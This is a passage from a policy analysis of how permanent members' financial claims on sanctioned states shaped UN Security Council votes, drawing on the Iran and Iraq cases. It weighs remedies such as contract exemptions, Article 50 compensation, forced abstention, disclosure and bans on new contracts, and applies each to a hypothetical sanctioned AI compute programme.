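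The exemption removed an obvious reason for Russia to use its veto, though this does not prove that Russia would otherwise have done so. But it also let Iran keep building part of its nuclear programme and gain experience of running a reactor. That risk was fairly small because Russia supplied the fuel and had agreed to take back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Iran's enrichment plants, which could have made material for a bomb, stayed under the ban.

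Resolution 2231 has several clauses that protect business if sanctions return:

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed before the snapback | Sanctions do not apply retroactively | The work must be consistent with the earlier sanctions too |
| Payments by sanctioned Iranian bodies | They may pay what they owed under contracts made before their listing | They must meet the conditions set in 2006 |
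| Agreed changes at the Fordow and Arak nuclear sites | Foreign work may continue after a snapback | It must follow the deal |
| Suppliers that sanctions stop from delivering | States should keep Iran from claiming damages | Each state must arrange this in its own law |

Under the limit in the first row, a company cannot use an old contract to do what the restored sanctions forbid. This removes much of the protection, so the clause mainly protects ordinary trade.

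A similar clause in 1990 could have changed Russia's conduct over Iraq, depending on what it covered. It would not have helped Lukoil, which signed its contract seven years after the sanctions began. But Russia's loans predated the sanctions, and a right to automatic repayment from the UN's escrow account would have given Russia much of what Yeltsin asked for in 1994. Saddam Hussein could then hardly have offered repayment as a reward, because the UN would already have been making it.

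An exemption for an AI programme could let a data centre keep running existing models and send the income to its foreign lenders. If the exemption covered the loan in the worked example, the lender would no longer need to veto the sanctions to protect its $3.8 billion. But the borrower could quickly switch the same chips from serving customers to training a banned model, whereas Iran would have needed a separate plant to turn Bushehr's spent fuel into bomb material. The exemption would therefore be safe only with constant monitoring of how the borrower used the chips.

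### Compensation for states that lose money

Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that faces "special economic problems" from carrying out sanctions has the right to consult the Security Council about a solution. The Council has no duty to pay, and the UN has no fund for this purpose.

Twenty-one states, including Jordan, India, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, applied for help over the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, claiming total losses of more than $30 billion. The Sanctions Committee examined the requests and recommended help, and the Security Council passed on appeals to donors. Most of the money came from outside the UN. A group of donor governments led by the United States pledged roughly $16 billion, mainly to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, the states that mattered most to the military coalition. Jordan also kept importing Iraqi oil, and the committee took note of the imports without taking further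 action.

The Soviet Union did not apply under Article 50, although Iraq had stopped repaying it. Gulf governments reportedly promised Moscow about $4 billion in credit later that year, while Washington was seeking Soviet support for the use of force. A permanent member can therefore be compensated, but donors are more likely to offer compensation privately to win its vote than to follow Article 50.

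A formal claim would probably have done little for Russia in the 1990s. Ivanov's figure of $22.7 billion in losses was more than the donors had pledged to all the frontline states, and it measured lost sales rather than lost profit. Smaller payments linked to Russia's actual loss could have weakened its interest in lifting the sanctions. But they would have had to last as long as the sanctions, and the United States would have been paying for Soviet arms sales to Iraq.

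For AI sanctions, donors could pay a lender the $3.8 billion it expects to lose over three years. This would be cheap if the sanctions prevented a serious danger. But the payment could also encourage other governments to lend to risky AI programmes because they expect similar compensation. Donors could reduce that risk by covering only part of each loss, and only on loans made before a published date.

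### Abstention by interested members

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires "a party to a dispute", even a permanent member, to abstain from Security Council decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). The rule does not cover sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII. Permanent members kept their full veto there in a compromise that President Roosevelt proposed at the Yalta conference in 1945. A creditor of the sanctioned state is also not usually a party to the dispute.

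Council members rarely follow even this narrow rule. The last clear case of a member doing so was in 1960, when Argentina abstained on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. After Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway objected that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter.

Most reform proposals seek to enforce Article 27(3) or to limit the use of the veto in cases of mass atrocities. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members promised to apply the article fully, but they did not extend it to sanctions or to financial interests. A binding extension would need a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

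If the Charter had required Russia to abstain because of its claims on Iraq, the Council would probably have adopted smart sanctions in mid-2001, since only Russia threatened a veto. The rule would have had little effect on Russia's campaign to lift the sanctions, because Russia never came close to winning a vote to lift them.

In October 1997, seven of the Security Council's fifteen members, including all five permanent members, had debts, contracts or companies with an interest in Iraq. If a rule had required all seven to abstain, the remaining eight could not have reached the nine votes needed to adopt anything. Excluding only countries with claims above $4 billion would have left the United States and Britain free to vote, which Russia and France would have called unfair.

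The same would happen with a large AI programme, whose suppliers and lenders would probably include the United States and China. A voluntary pledge not to use the veto to protect a financial claim is more realistic. A state that made the pledge could still vote no. The sponsors could then treat the draft as adopted only if that state agreed not to count its vote as a veto, and it would be free to change its mind.

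### Disclosure and a ban on new contracts

A disclosure rule would require Council members to declare their loans, guarantees, revenue shares and large contracts in a country before voting on sanctions against it. Russia's main claims on Iraq were already public, so the rule would have revealed little about them. Lukoil signed its contract at a public ceremony, newspapers discussed the debt for years, and Ivanov openly cited Russia's commercial interests in 2001. But Iraq's oil allocations to Russian politicians and the cash payments at its Moscow embassy were secret. Exposing them earlier might have weakened the pro-Iraqi lobby, if Russia had reported them honestly.

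Disclosure would be more useful for AI, because outsiders may not know about a state fund's stake in a data centre or a prepaid supply of computing. It would also show other members how much it might cost to win a vote. The Secretary-General's staff could publish the declarations and check them against company accounts.

The Council could also prevent claims by banning new contracts from the start. It has done something similar twice. In resolution 301 of 1971, on Namibia, it declared that if a future lawful government challenged contracts South Africa had granted there since October 1966, other governments should not defend those contracts. In August 2017 it banned new joint ventures with North Korea, and a month later it ordered most existing ones to close. It exempted a Russian port and railway project and Chinese hydroelectric projects, accommodating the interests of two permanent members.

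In 2006 the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed a way to enforce such a ban. An international body would announce that future loans to a particular regime were illegitimate, and later governments could refuse to repay them. Knowing this in advance, most lenders would stay away. If the Council had applied this idea to oil contracts in 1990, Lukoil would have had little reason to sign in 1997, because any later Iraqi government could have cancelled the contract without paying compensation.

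The ban would have been easiest to pass in 1990, when the Soviet Union voted for sanctions that stopped a profitable trade and had no contract for West Qurna-2 to protect. By 1998 Russia would probably have vetoed it. The ban would not have greatly changed Russia's policy, since Moscow was already seeking an easing of the oil embargo in 1994 and the contract was worth at most about $1.5 billion to the Russian state. It would have done more to stop Iraq from offering oil fields to several permanent members at once.

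For an AI programme, the ban would have to cover promises of future chip purchases, data centres and access to models. As old chips lose value, these promises could become worth more to a creditor than its existing loans. The Council could allow contracts again once inspectors confirmed compliance, and require open bidding so that the target could not promise the contracts in advance to a friendly government.

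Neither rule would have stopped Iraq from threatening in 2001 to cut off Russian suppliers, because that threat concerned current trade. To prevent it, the Council would have had to make the UN buy civilian goods by open tender instead of letting Baghdad choose the suppliers. Iraq would have resisted this, as it resisted other limits on its control of the programme. In the worked AI example, however, open tenders for the supervised computing services would remove the borrower's $1.1 billion threat against a lender that accepted inspections.
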